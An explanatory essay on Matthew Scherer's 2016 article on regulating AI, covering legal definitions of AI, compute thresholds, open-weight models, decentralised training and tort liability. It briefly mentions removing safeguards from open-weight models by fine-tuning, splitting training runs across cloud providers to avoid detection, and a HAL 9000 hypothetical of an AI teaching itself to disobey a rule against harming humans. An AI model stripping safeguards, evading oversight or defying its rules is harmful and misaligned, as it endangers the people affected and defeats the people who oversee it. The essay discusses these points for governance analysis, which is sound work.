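# Matthew Scherer's 2016 article on why artificial intelligence is hard to regulate

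## What does the article argue, and why is AI hard to define in law?

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) is a law review article about whether governments can manage the dangers of artificial intelligence, and which legal tools they should use. Scherer was then an attorney in Portland, Oregon. He posted a draft on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on 31 May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* printed the final version in spring 2016. Public warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak had led him to the subject, according to Conn (2016), in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*

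Scherer had very little law to study. A few American states had passed statutes on self-driving cars and drones. Virtually no court had decided who should be held responsible when an AI system causes harm, and legal scholars had written little about regulating AI.

Scherer's framing comes from Peter Huber, who coined the term "public risk" in 1985 for a threat to health or safety that is mass-produced, widely distributed and largely outside the understanding and control of the people who bear it. The standard examples were nuclear power, industrial pollution and mass-market goods. Scherer thought AI would almost certainly become a public risk too.

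The law can address a public risk before or after harm occurs. Ex ante regulation applies beforehand, for example through product licensing or oversight of research. Ex post regulation applies afterwards, mainly through tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else harms them. Many tort claims require the victim to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but strict liability claims do not.

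Scherer argued that AI would be "exceptionally difficult to regulate" compared with older public risks, though not impossible. He gave three groups of reasons, which the legal scholar John Danaher broke down into eight problems in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. One is how to define AI. Three concern ex post regulation: designers may not foresee what their systems do, the people legally responsible for a system may lose control of it, or everyone may lose control of it. The last four concern ex ante regulation: developers can work with little visible infrastructure, they can work far apart from one another, they can use separately made components, and outsiders may be unable to inspect how those components work.

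### The definitional argument

Danaher restated the problem of definition as an argument with two premises. The first is that an effective regulatory system will be difficult to build if regulators cannot adequately define what they regulate. The second is that nobody can adequately define "artificial intelligence". He concluded that an effective system for regulating AI will be difficult to build. Scherer spent nearly all his effort on the second premise.

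Scherer argued that the difficulty lies in defining "intelligence", not "artificial". Humans are the only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent, so definitions of intelligence usually list human traits such as self-awareness, language use, or the ability to learn and to reason. Each of those traits is also hard to define. John McCarthy, the computer scientist usually credited with the term "artificial intelligence", conceded that nobody had a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence.

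Specialists had not agreed on a definition of AI. The leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave eight definitions in four categories: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to convince a questioner that it is a person, belongs to "acting humanly". Turing proposed a test of behaviour because he considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss.

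Other early researchers tied intelligence to particular feats, and there the standard kept moving. Chess was once a mark of intelligence. Computers played passable chess by the 1960s and beat the best human player in 1997, whereupon people concluded that chess had never been much of a sign of intelligence. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." A statute that relied on the everyday meaning of "AI" would therefore lose its grip on each technology at about the time the technology began to work. (A statute with its own written definition has less to fear here, since a shift in ordinary speech does not change the written text.)

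By 2016 the most common approach was to define AI in terms of goals. McCarthy called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and Russell and Norvig built their book around the "rational agent", which acts to get the best expected outcome. Scherer objected that this replaces one hard-to-define word with another. In ordinary English a goal is an intention, and whether a machine can have intentions is a metaphysical question that a court cannot settle. If a drafter instead defines a goal as any end that someone can state specifically, then even a simple stamping machine has the goal of stamping.

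The remaining candidate was "acting rationally", which does not refer to minds or intentions. Scherer found this definition both too broad and too narrow. It covers chess programs and computer opponents in video games, which seek the best result within fixed rules and endanger nobody. It also excludes programs that act irrationally, though these may be more dangerous because their behaviour is hard to predict. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A definition based on achieving goals would exclude the car because it fails at its goal.

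Scherer rejected the existing definitions of AI and declined to propose one for statutes. For the article, he defined AI as machines that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them, a definition he called "blissfully circular". Danaher suspected that this was too narrow. It also looks too broad. Long division takes some intelligence when a person does it, so the definition includes pocket calculators.

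### How much does a bad definition matter?

Scherer did not think the problem was insurmountable. He argued that legislators and judges have always had to write precise legal definitions for imprecise terms. Any definition of AI would probably cover too much or too little, but that problem is also familiar in law. He pointed to Oregon, where the courts have rules for interpreting statutory terms they classify as "inexact".

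Danaher took the same reply further and used it against the first premise. Governments regulate energy, medicine and transport, even though all three words are vague. Whether AI can be adequately defined depends on what counts as "adequate". No definition will provide necessary and sufficient conditions, a test that every AI system passes and nothing else does. It is much easier to write a definition that covers most of the systems of interest and lets officials address the risks. Danaher would put a vague and over-inclusive definition in the statute and let regulators decide what deserves their attention.

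That works for a statute that only gives a regulator authority over a field and leaves it to write narrower rules. It works much less well when a duty or penalty depends directly on the definition, because a company then has to know in advance whether its product is covered. Schuett based his argument on this second situation. He drew six requirements for a legal definition from European and American legal principles. It must not cover cases that need no regulation, and must not miss cases that do. It must be precise and understandable. It should be practicable, so that someone with ordinary information can apply it, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements have some legal force. Under American due process doctrine, for instance, a law is invalid if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning.

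Schuett judged that existing definitions of AI were over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise. He found it debatable whether they were understandable and practicable, and flexibility was the only requirement they clearly met. Scherer argued that the law copes with imprecise words all the time. Schuett answered that some words are vaguer than others and "AI" is among the vaguest. He added that if the legislature leaves the word vague, the courts have to work out a meaning that satisfies the same requirements.

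Schuett proposed defining a law's scope by the risk it addresses instead of by the term "AI." A legislator can identify that risk by a system's technique, application, or capabilities. His sample clause covers facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and a developer could tell at once whether it applied. By Schuett's own scoring, none of the three criteria alone avoids both over- and under-inclusion. An industrial robot and a vending machine, for example, can both manipulate physical objects, but they pose very different dangers. He therefore recommended combining the criteria. He also doubted that lists of applications would help much with a generally intelligent system, and that doubt has become important since.

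Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, were more pessimistic than Scherer about defining AI, but less worried by the difficulty. They argued that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI, and that laws written for one target have already affected others. They thought California's definition of a "bot" was so broad that a person's smartphone might make its owner one. Their main advice was to "regulate verbs, not nouns". If the law prohibits dangerous driving, for example, it doesn't matter whether the driver is a robot. Where the law has to distinguish robots from other things, they preferred case-by-case judgement, which courts are generally better placed to exercise than legislators. If there must be a fixed definition, they thought regulators should write it and it should be short-lived.

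This advice removes the problem for much of AI law. A law against fraud, for example, applies whatever software the fraudster uses. The advice helps less with ex ante regulation, which acts before harmful conduct happens, because a rule about testing or licensing has to specify which systems it covers. Scherer's definitional problem therefore mostly affects this kind of regulation.

Scherer had come to a similar view four years earlier about who should write the definition. He proposed a new agency to certify AI systems as safe, and called the definition of AI perhaps the most important policy decision it would face. The agency would publish a draft definition months before voting on it, take public comments, and review the text periodically as the industry changed. He chose an agency mostly because he thought legislatures and courts would be particularly bad at the job. But he wanted the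 legislature to ratify each definition, because the definition determines how far the agency's power extends and he thought an agency should not set its own limits. He did not discuss the drawback that an agency chosen for its ability to keep up with the industry would have to wait for the legislature every time it revised the definition.

### One hundred definitions

In 2016 all this was largely hypothetical, but by 2025 there were enough official texts to count. Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Wayne Law Review*, examined one hundred AI policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He gathered them from news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, and kept those that a government or international body had adopted and that dealt specifically with AI. He then coded every word of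 each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, so "learning" and "adapting", for instance, counted as one element.

No element was close to universal. The most common, autonomy or decision-making, appeared in 54 of the hundred policies.

| Element of the definition | Policies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| Runs on a particular substrate, usually a machine | 48 |
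| Is a "system" | 48 |
| Learns or adapts | 46 |
| Generates output | 42 |
| Mimics some human attribute | 36 |
| Has objectives or goals | 33 |
| Infers or reasons | 31 |
| Uses a specific architecture | 17 |
| No definition at all | 32 |

Weitzel judged that a quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions broad enough to cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. This was roughly the problem Scherer had illustrated with his stamping machine, now present in actual legislation. Some attempts at precision added little, such as the explanation in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act that "machine-based" refers to the fact that AI systems run on machines.

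The 32 policies without a definition are weaker evidence than they seem. Many are non-binding declarations and strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and a declaration of principles can work without a definition. Some of the omissions were deliberate. UNESCO said it declined to give a single definition because it would have to change with the technology. New Zealand's charter on government algorithms omits a technical definition and directs signatories to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences, which is close to what Schuett recommended. But Weitzel also found binding laws with no definition, citing China and Taiwan.

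So the second premise of the argument, that nobody can adequately define AI, has held up well. The survey gives much less support to the first premise. It studies the wording of definitions and contains no case of a regulator applying a broad one to something as simple as a sundial. Dozens of governments also went ahead without a good definition. The EU's AI Act suggests why they could. Its general definition of an AI system is broad, but most of the heavy duties apply to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Schuett had already called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act an "empty shell".

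Weitzel thought vagueness had done damage. He noted that private AI investment in Europe flattened after 2021, and that companies that held products back from the EU cited legal uncertainty. This evidence is suggestive at best. Weitzel acknowledged that companies have reasons to complain about any regulation, but answered that some of the same industry leaders were asking for regulation elsewhere.

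### Counting operations instead

A list of high-risk uses works for a system with one use but works badly for a general-purpose model, which may draft a letter for one customer and look for software flaws for the next. Schuett had expected lists of applications to fail for such models. Legislators turned instead to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scherer had mentioned a threshold of computational power only in passing, as one feature that might disqualify a system from testing before certification, and did not suggest using it to define AI.

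Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The model's provider then takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risk. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. Both laws still have to define a general-purpose or foundation model in words, partly by its generality, but they then rely mainly on the number of operations to identify the models they target.

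By Schuett's requirements, a compute threshold is more precise, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has paid for and nobody has to decide whether a machine has intentions. But the threshold covers the right models only as long as models that use more compute are also more dangerous.

In December 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a reason to doubt that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter. So those models are not "frontier models" even on California's inclusive way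 of counting, and the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model does not apply to them.

Anthropic's statement that "most" of its models fell below the threshold does not exempt it from SB 53, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer." In the same thread, another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶. But a developer efficient enough to keep every model under the threshold would fall outside SB 53, however capable its models were. Europe's lower threshold should cover more Claude models, though not necessarily all, since Anthropic added that many had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

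Lowering the threshold draws the opposite complaint, that it covers too many developers. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic that set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"; 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the post. In November he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

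That last figure is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's, at least as a description of the frontier in general. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ operations, they are less than a factor of ten above the 10²⁵ threshold, which can't be raised much without excluding them. Still, Sacks has a point with "eventually", because more small firms will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Better training methods will also let more capable models fall below it. A fixed number therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow, which was Scherer's objection to "acting rationally".

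Both laws have ways to soften this. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers much of Sacks's complaint, although revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model poses none. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. This is close to Scherer's division of labour, with the useful difference that elected politicians need only refrain from objecting. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

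AI companies are also looking at pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on this measure. Loss reflects what the computing achieved, so it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend at all on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

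## Why would rules made in advance miss AI development?

Even with a perfect definition of AI, a regulator who wanted to license or inspect its development would have to find the people doing it. Scherer wrote that regulators had little trouble finding who was creating the public risks of the twentieth century, and where. Nuclear plants, chemical works and factories for consumer goods needed expensive sites that only governments and large corporations could afford, and the staff had to work where the machinery stood. Scherer thought four features of AI development might keep regulators from noticing who was doing it or where.

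### Discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque

Discreetness means that AI development can proceed with little visible infrastructure. The legal scholar John McGinnis wrote in 2009 that the institutions doing AI research were "no richer than colleges". Scherer thought even this overstated the resources required, because anyone with a fairly modern personal computer and an internet connection could contribute from a garage or a dorm room. He considered this the most jarring difference between AI and older public risks.

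Diffuseness means that the people working on one component can be far apart and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code on GitHub. By 18 April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On 2 April alone, nine users made nineteen changes. According to their profiles, two were in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India. Two gave no location, and Scherer does not account for the ninth. A group of maintainers decides which changes enter the official version, but they need not share an employer or a country either.

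Discreteness, as distinct from discreetness, means that people can make the components of a system at different times and places without conscious coordination. Someone who improves a library like scikit-learn cannot know who will use it later, or for what. Neither can the makers of commercial off-the-shelf components, which developers have good reason to use because they are cheap. Scherer doubted that anyone built AI systems entirely from scratch.

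Scherer used "opacity" to mean that a system's inner workings may be secret and hard to reverse engineer. He contrasted AI with the car, which has roughly 30,000 parts. Its designers, parts makers and mechanics all understand how those parts interact. A software component may be just as easy to buy, but its code is often proprietary, so neither the customer nor the manufacturer who builds it into a product might notice a flaw.

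These features make AI development harder to regulate when they occur together. Suppose volunteers in four countries write a software library, and a company in a fifth country combines it with components it bought and sells the result. The volunteers have no contract with the company or with one another, and the company can't see inside the components it bought. If one of the five governments regulates its own citizens' part in the project, the work may continue much as before. Scherer thought even a large firm could respond to strict rules by moving its AI work abroad, because the infrastructure was cheap and took up little space. He expected many firms to do so because advances in AI bring a competitive advantage.

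### Secret workings and unreadable ones

Danaher rated diffuseness and opacity as the most serious of the four problems. His summary of opacity covers both Scherer's concern, that companies keep their components secret, and a different one, that a system may be hard to reverse-engineer because it is creative and autonomous.

The second problem has grown with machine learning, because nobody writes out the rules that a trained model follows. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings called weights until the model's outputs improve. A developer can have all the weights and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this "intrinsic opacity."

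Scherer proposed disclosure as a remedy. A legislature could require companies to publish the code and specifications of AI systems they offer for sale, or it could reward openness with tax breaks or limits on liability. This would reduce secrecy, but it would do much less to make a model understandable, because people still couldn't interpret the numbers inside it. Outsiders could at least run their own tests on the model.

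Even developers who give their models away still keep much about them secret. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes "open weights", where anyone can download and run the trained model, from "open source", where the developer also releases the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of what hardware the developers had used for at least 40% of top models.

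A disclosure law could require all of this, but it would need broader terms than Scherer's. "Code and specifications" adequately describes an ordinary program, but a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data and weights. Requiring developers to publish weights would reduce opacity, but it would also let anyone copy the model, which would make the problem of discreetness worse. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid that, but fewer people could check the model.

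### The bet on large firms

Scherer thought the law already had ways to deal with opacity and discreteness. Cars also contain parts from many companies, and courts worked out long ago how to divide the liability. He found discreetness and diffuseness somewhat harder, but argued that although scattered individuals could develop AI, they probably wouldn't be the important developers.

Scherer noted that large companies were investing heavily in AI. Google paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years, and IBM, Facebook and Microsoft had large projects of their own. He argued that economies of scale would favour such companies, and that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build strong AI for many years.

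If he was right, much of the difficulty goes away. A regulator can put the duty on whoever assembles the finished system, as governments do with carmakers, instead of tracing every contributor to scikit-learn. The assembler only has to be big enough for the regulator to find.

To show how far individuals were from the necessary computing power, Scherer compared machines with the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. The best supercomputer of 2015 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ and a typical laptop 5 × 10¹⁰. He described the gaps as two and eight orders of magnitude, which would be factors of 100 and 100 million. His own figures give smaller ones:

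- brain to supercomputer: 10¹⁸ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 30
- brain to laptop: 10¹⁸ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁰) = 20 million

The slip doesn't affect his argument, which depends on the gap between the two machines. The supercomputer had the computing power of nearly 700,000 laptops. The brain is the weaker part of the comparison, because nobody knows whether matching its raw speed is either necessary or enough for strong AI. Companies have also passed that speed and gone on building larger sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres. That is 160 times the figure for the brain, though these operations are less precise than the ones used to rank supercomputers in 2015.

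### Visible from orbit

Horinger is also good evidence that the largest AI projects are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity mainly from commercial satellite photographs. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could draw. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured blur of moving fans showed which buildings were in use. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

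Outsiders with no access to Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, could still follow it building by building. Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would be even harder to miss.

The threat to move abroad also looks weaker at this scale. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger so far at $6.4 billion, and says its buildings have taken about two years on average to get from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. A firm cannot quickly move such a site to escape a new law, though it may be able to rent computing abroad instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, found that large American companies dominate AI computing, but cautioned that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available through cloud services.

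Satellite photographs have limits too. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips. A photograph of a cooling tower also can't show whether the computers below are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing probably isn't used for frontier AI, even with investment approaching $1 trillion a year. A regulator can find the buildings easily, but it needs records or inspections to learn what happens inside them.

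### Building a model and copying one

All this helps only as long as having a powerful model means building one. Once a developer has released the weights, it doesn't.

On 3 December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of benchmarks, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka noted that the real gaps may be longer, because laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything.

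The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not public. Open-weight developers may therefore be further behind than they appear on public tests. Even a ten-month lag gives a government little time to write rules before open models catch up.

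Kimi is consistent with Scherer's prediction about who builds the leading systems. Its developer, Moonshot, is a company that any government can identify, even if it competes with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, as Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* said of an earlier version. The difficulty for regulators begins after the release, when anyone can download the weights and no one can recall them. Further training can then change how the model behaves, or remove its safeguards, with a small fraction of the original computing. Someone who does this is like Scherer's dorm-room developer, but starts with a nearly complete frontier system instead of a library of code.

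Running the model is harder than copying it. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, pointed out that anyone who wants to run an open-weight model at scale still needs specialised computing, usually in a central data centre, where governments can intervene. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that someone could secretly run a rival to ChatGPT with millions of users, but it is less reassuring about a small group that wants one copy for its own purposes and can rent a few servers.

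The decision to release an open-weight model is the last point at which one identifiable party controls it. Rules made in advance can govern that decision, but rules for the copies face nearly all the problems Scherer described. A country that imports its open-weight models does not control their release either.

### Training without a large site

Scherer's prediction would fail more completely if scattered groups could train a frontier model together. Until recently, the need for very fast connections between chips prevented this. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a training run must share their results, traditionally several times a second, which required a single large data centre. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately for up to 500 steps before pooling its results with the others, which cuts the traffic by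 a similar factor with only a small loss in performance.

Kryś and colleagues separated two uses of these methods that people tend to confuse in policy debates. In "distributed" training, one company spreads a run across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Regulators then have more sites to track, but the company responsible is as easy to identify as before. In "decentralised" training, many contributors pool their machines over the internet with no central coordinator. No project had fully achieved this by July 2025, but it would combine discreetness and diffuseness in the way Scherer feared, and there would be no obvious way to shut it down. Some researchers want this outcome. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a training protocol meant to let networks of smaller actors build capable models, and describes the concentration of computing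 as a bottleneck to attack.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models. The runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that they would, because the runs would have to find enough contributors. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4 but not for a frontier model of 2025. Spreading a run across 10,000 sites might also take six times as much computing for the same result.

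An easier way for a company to avoid attention would be to split one training run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a modest customer. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try it, but thought providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade.

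Frontier runs are also only part of the problem, because the computing needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, estimated how much of the improvement extra computing could explain, and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate was that the computing required for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no fall at all to fiftyfold. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on how much extra computing helps, which they could measure in only three families of models.

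At the central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 6 × 10²³ operations in just under three years. The largest decentralised runs had already reached that size by the end of 2025. At fourfold a year, the lowest central figure from the three families, the same reduction would take nearly four years. Scattered groups would probably need longer in either case, since the leading companies keep some of their best methods secret. But to escape a rule that relies on finding large data centres, these groups would only have to reach the level of capability the rule was meant to control, even if they remained behind the frontier.

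## Why might lawsuits after the harm fall short?

If rules made in advance miss a dangerous system, the people it injures can still sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Scherer thought this could fail with AI in two ways. A court might find an injury so hard to foresee that it holds no one liable, or people might lose control of a system that then does more harm than money can compensate for.

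### Harm that nobody foresaw

Negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Scherer's argument that this could leave victims of AI without compensation has five steps:

1. An AI system can search through far more options than a person can, including ones that people would never consider or would reject.
2. Designers want this, because unexpected solutions are much of what makes AI useful.
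3. A system that learns also changes with its experience after sale, which its designers can neither predict nor control.
4. A court might treat that experience as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability.
5. The victim might then have no way to obtain compensation.

Scherer illustrated the first step with examples from chess and cancer pathology. People short of time often settle for a solution that is good enough, a habit the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A chess program can calculate a good move that breaks the usual rules of strategy. In cancer pathology, doctors already suspected that the supportive tissue around a tumour, considered together with the cancer cells, might help to predict a patient's outcome. When C-Path, a machine-learning program, analysed breast cancer tissue, it found that the surrounding tissue was the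 better predictor of the two, contrary to prevailing medical opinion.

These examples show that a program can reach an answer its makers did not expect, but not that it can cause a kind of harm they did not expect. Scherer conceded that a chess program making a strange move is still only playing chess. C-Path was likewise still predicting how patients would fare. Any designer could foresee that a hospital relying on a wrong prediction might give a patient the wrong treatment, even without knowing which feature of the tissue would mislead the program. Neither example involves a system that changed after sale, so neither supports the third step. Scherer did expect bigger surprises as systems became more versatile.

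The argument depends on how precisely a designer has to foresee the harm. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, a lamp fell in, and the explosion burned a boy. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps. By that standard, the maker of a self-driving car only needs to foresee that the car might hit someone, not which odd manoeuvre it will learn.

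The second step also works against the developer. Scherer himself noted that designers intend these systems to act in unforeseeable ways, even if they don't intend the specific act. A company that sells a product for this ability is in a weak position to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

How broadly to describe the harm is still open to dispute. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Scherer cites, observed that some injury is foreseeable with any new technology, but how and when it happens may not be foreseeable to each possible defendant. Requiring only that "some injury" be foreseeable is too loose a test, because every product would meet it. The breadth of the description matters more for a general-purpose chatbot than for a car, because a chatbot can do harm in many more ways.

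### Four makers, one of them missing

Even when the harm was foreseeable, the victim has to find someone to pay for it, and AI systems often combine components from many makers. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, causing $1 million in losses. A court divides the fault among the robot's assembler (40%), the developer of its vision model (30%), the supplier of other software (20%) and the operator (10%). Nobody can trace the software supplier, which used a false name.

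In some places each defendant pays only its own share. In others, under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which then has to recover what it can from the others. In the last column of the table, the three remaining defendants are assumed to divide the missing share in proportion to their fault.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its share | Any one can be made to pay all |
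|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 40% | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Model developer | 30% | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Software supplier (missing) | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Operator | 10% | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| **Pedestrian receives** | | **$800,000** | **$1,000,000** |

Joint liability moves the $200,000 loss from the pedestrian to the other companies. That can be harsh, because if the assembler and the model developer had gone bankrupt, the operator would owe $1 million despite bearing only a tenth of the fault. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid suppliers they can't trace, and Scherer expected that it might lead them to manage their suppliers more tightly or do all the development themselves.

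Under both rules, the pedestrian has to prove what went wrong, which is harder when the components are opaque. Scherer cites an American case, *Ferguson v. Bombardier*, in which the plaintiffs blamed a plane crash on a defective autopilot. The trial court excluded one of their witnesses because his evidence was equally consistent with the defendants' explanation that the operator had loaded the plane badly. The appeal court upheld that ruling in 2007. A claim can fail for this reason even if the crash was foreseeable.

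Scherer did not think these problems made lawsuits unworkable. He argued that courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed, and that they could divide liability for AI much as they do for cars. Danaher, in his IEET commentary, doubted that foreseeability was a particularly serious problem. The law already has strict liability, and also vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for what another does. An employer, for example, pays for a delivery driver's careless driving at work whether or not it could have predicted it. Danaher thought the law could extend both kinds of liability to cover AI.

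Strict liability answers the worry about surprise well, but it doesn't remove the need to prove that the product caused the injury. In the United States it has traditionally applied to products, and Scherer warned that courts might regard AI as a service. That question is still open for chatbots, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), because courts have typically treated software as a service.

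Some people will also find strict liability unfair to developers. The legal scholar David Vladeck asked who should pay for the killings by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, if its makers had built in a rule against harming humans and HAL had taught itself to disobey it. Making the makers pay might be justified because they can absorb the cost more easily than the victims.

### A car and two chatbots

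Courts have since begun to hear claims over injuries from AI, though only one of the three best-known American cases has reached a verdict.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

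Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and he had admitted that driving safely was his job. Judge Beth Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, and let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was one of them. The victims' experts argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months McGee had owned the car. Bloom described the dangers the experts had identified as foreseeable. It was enough that Tesla could foresee inattentive drivers, even if it could not foresee a dropped phone at that junction. She accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone whatever the design, but the victims did not have to rule that out before trial.

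The jury considered a strict liability claim over Autopilot's design, and foreseeability was still part of that claim. One of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. So Danaher's remedy does not eliminate foreseeability, but these tests concern types of use and risk, which are much easier to foresee than a particular act.

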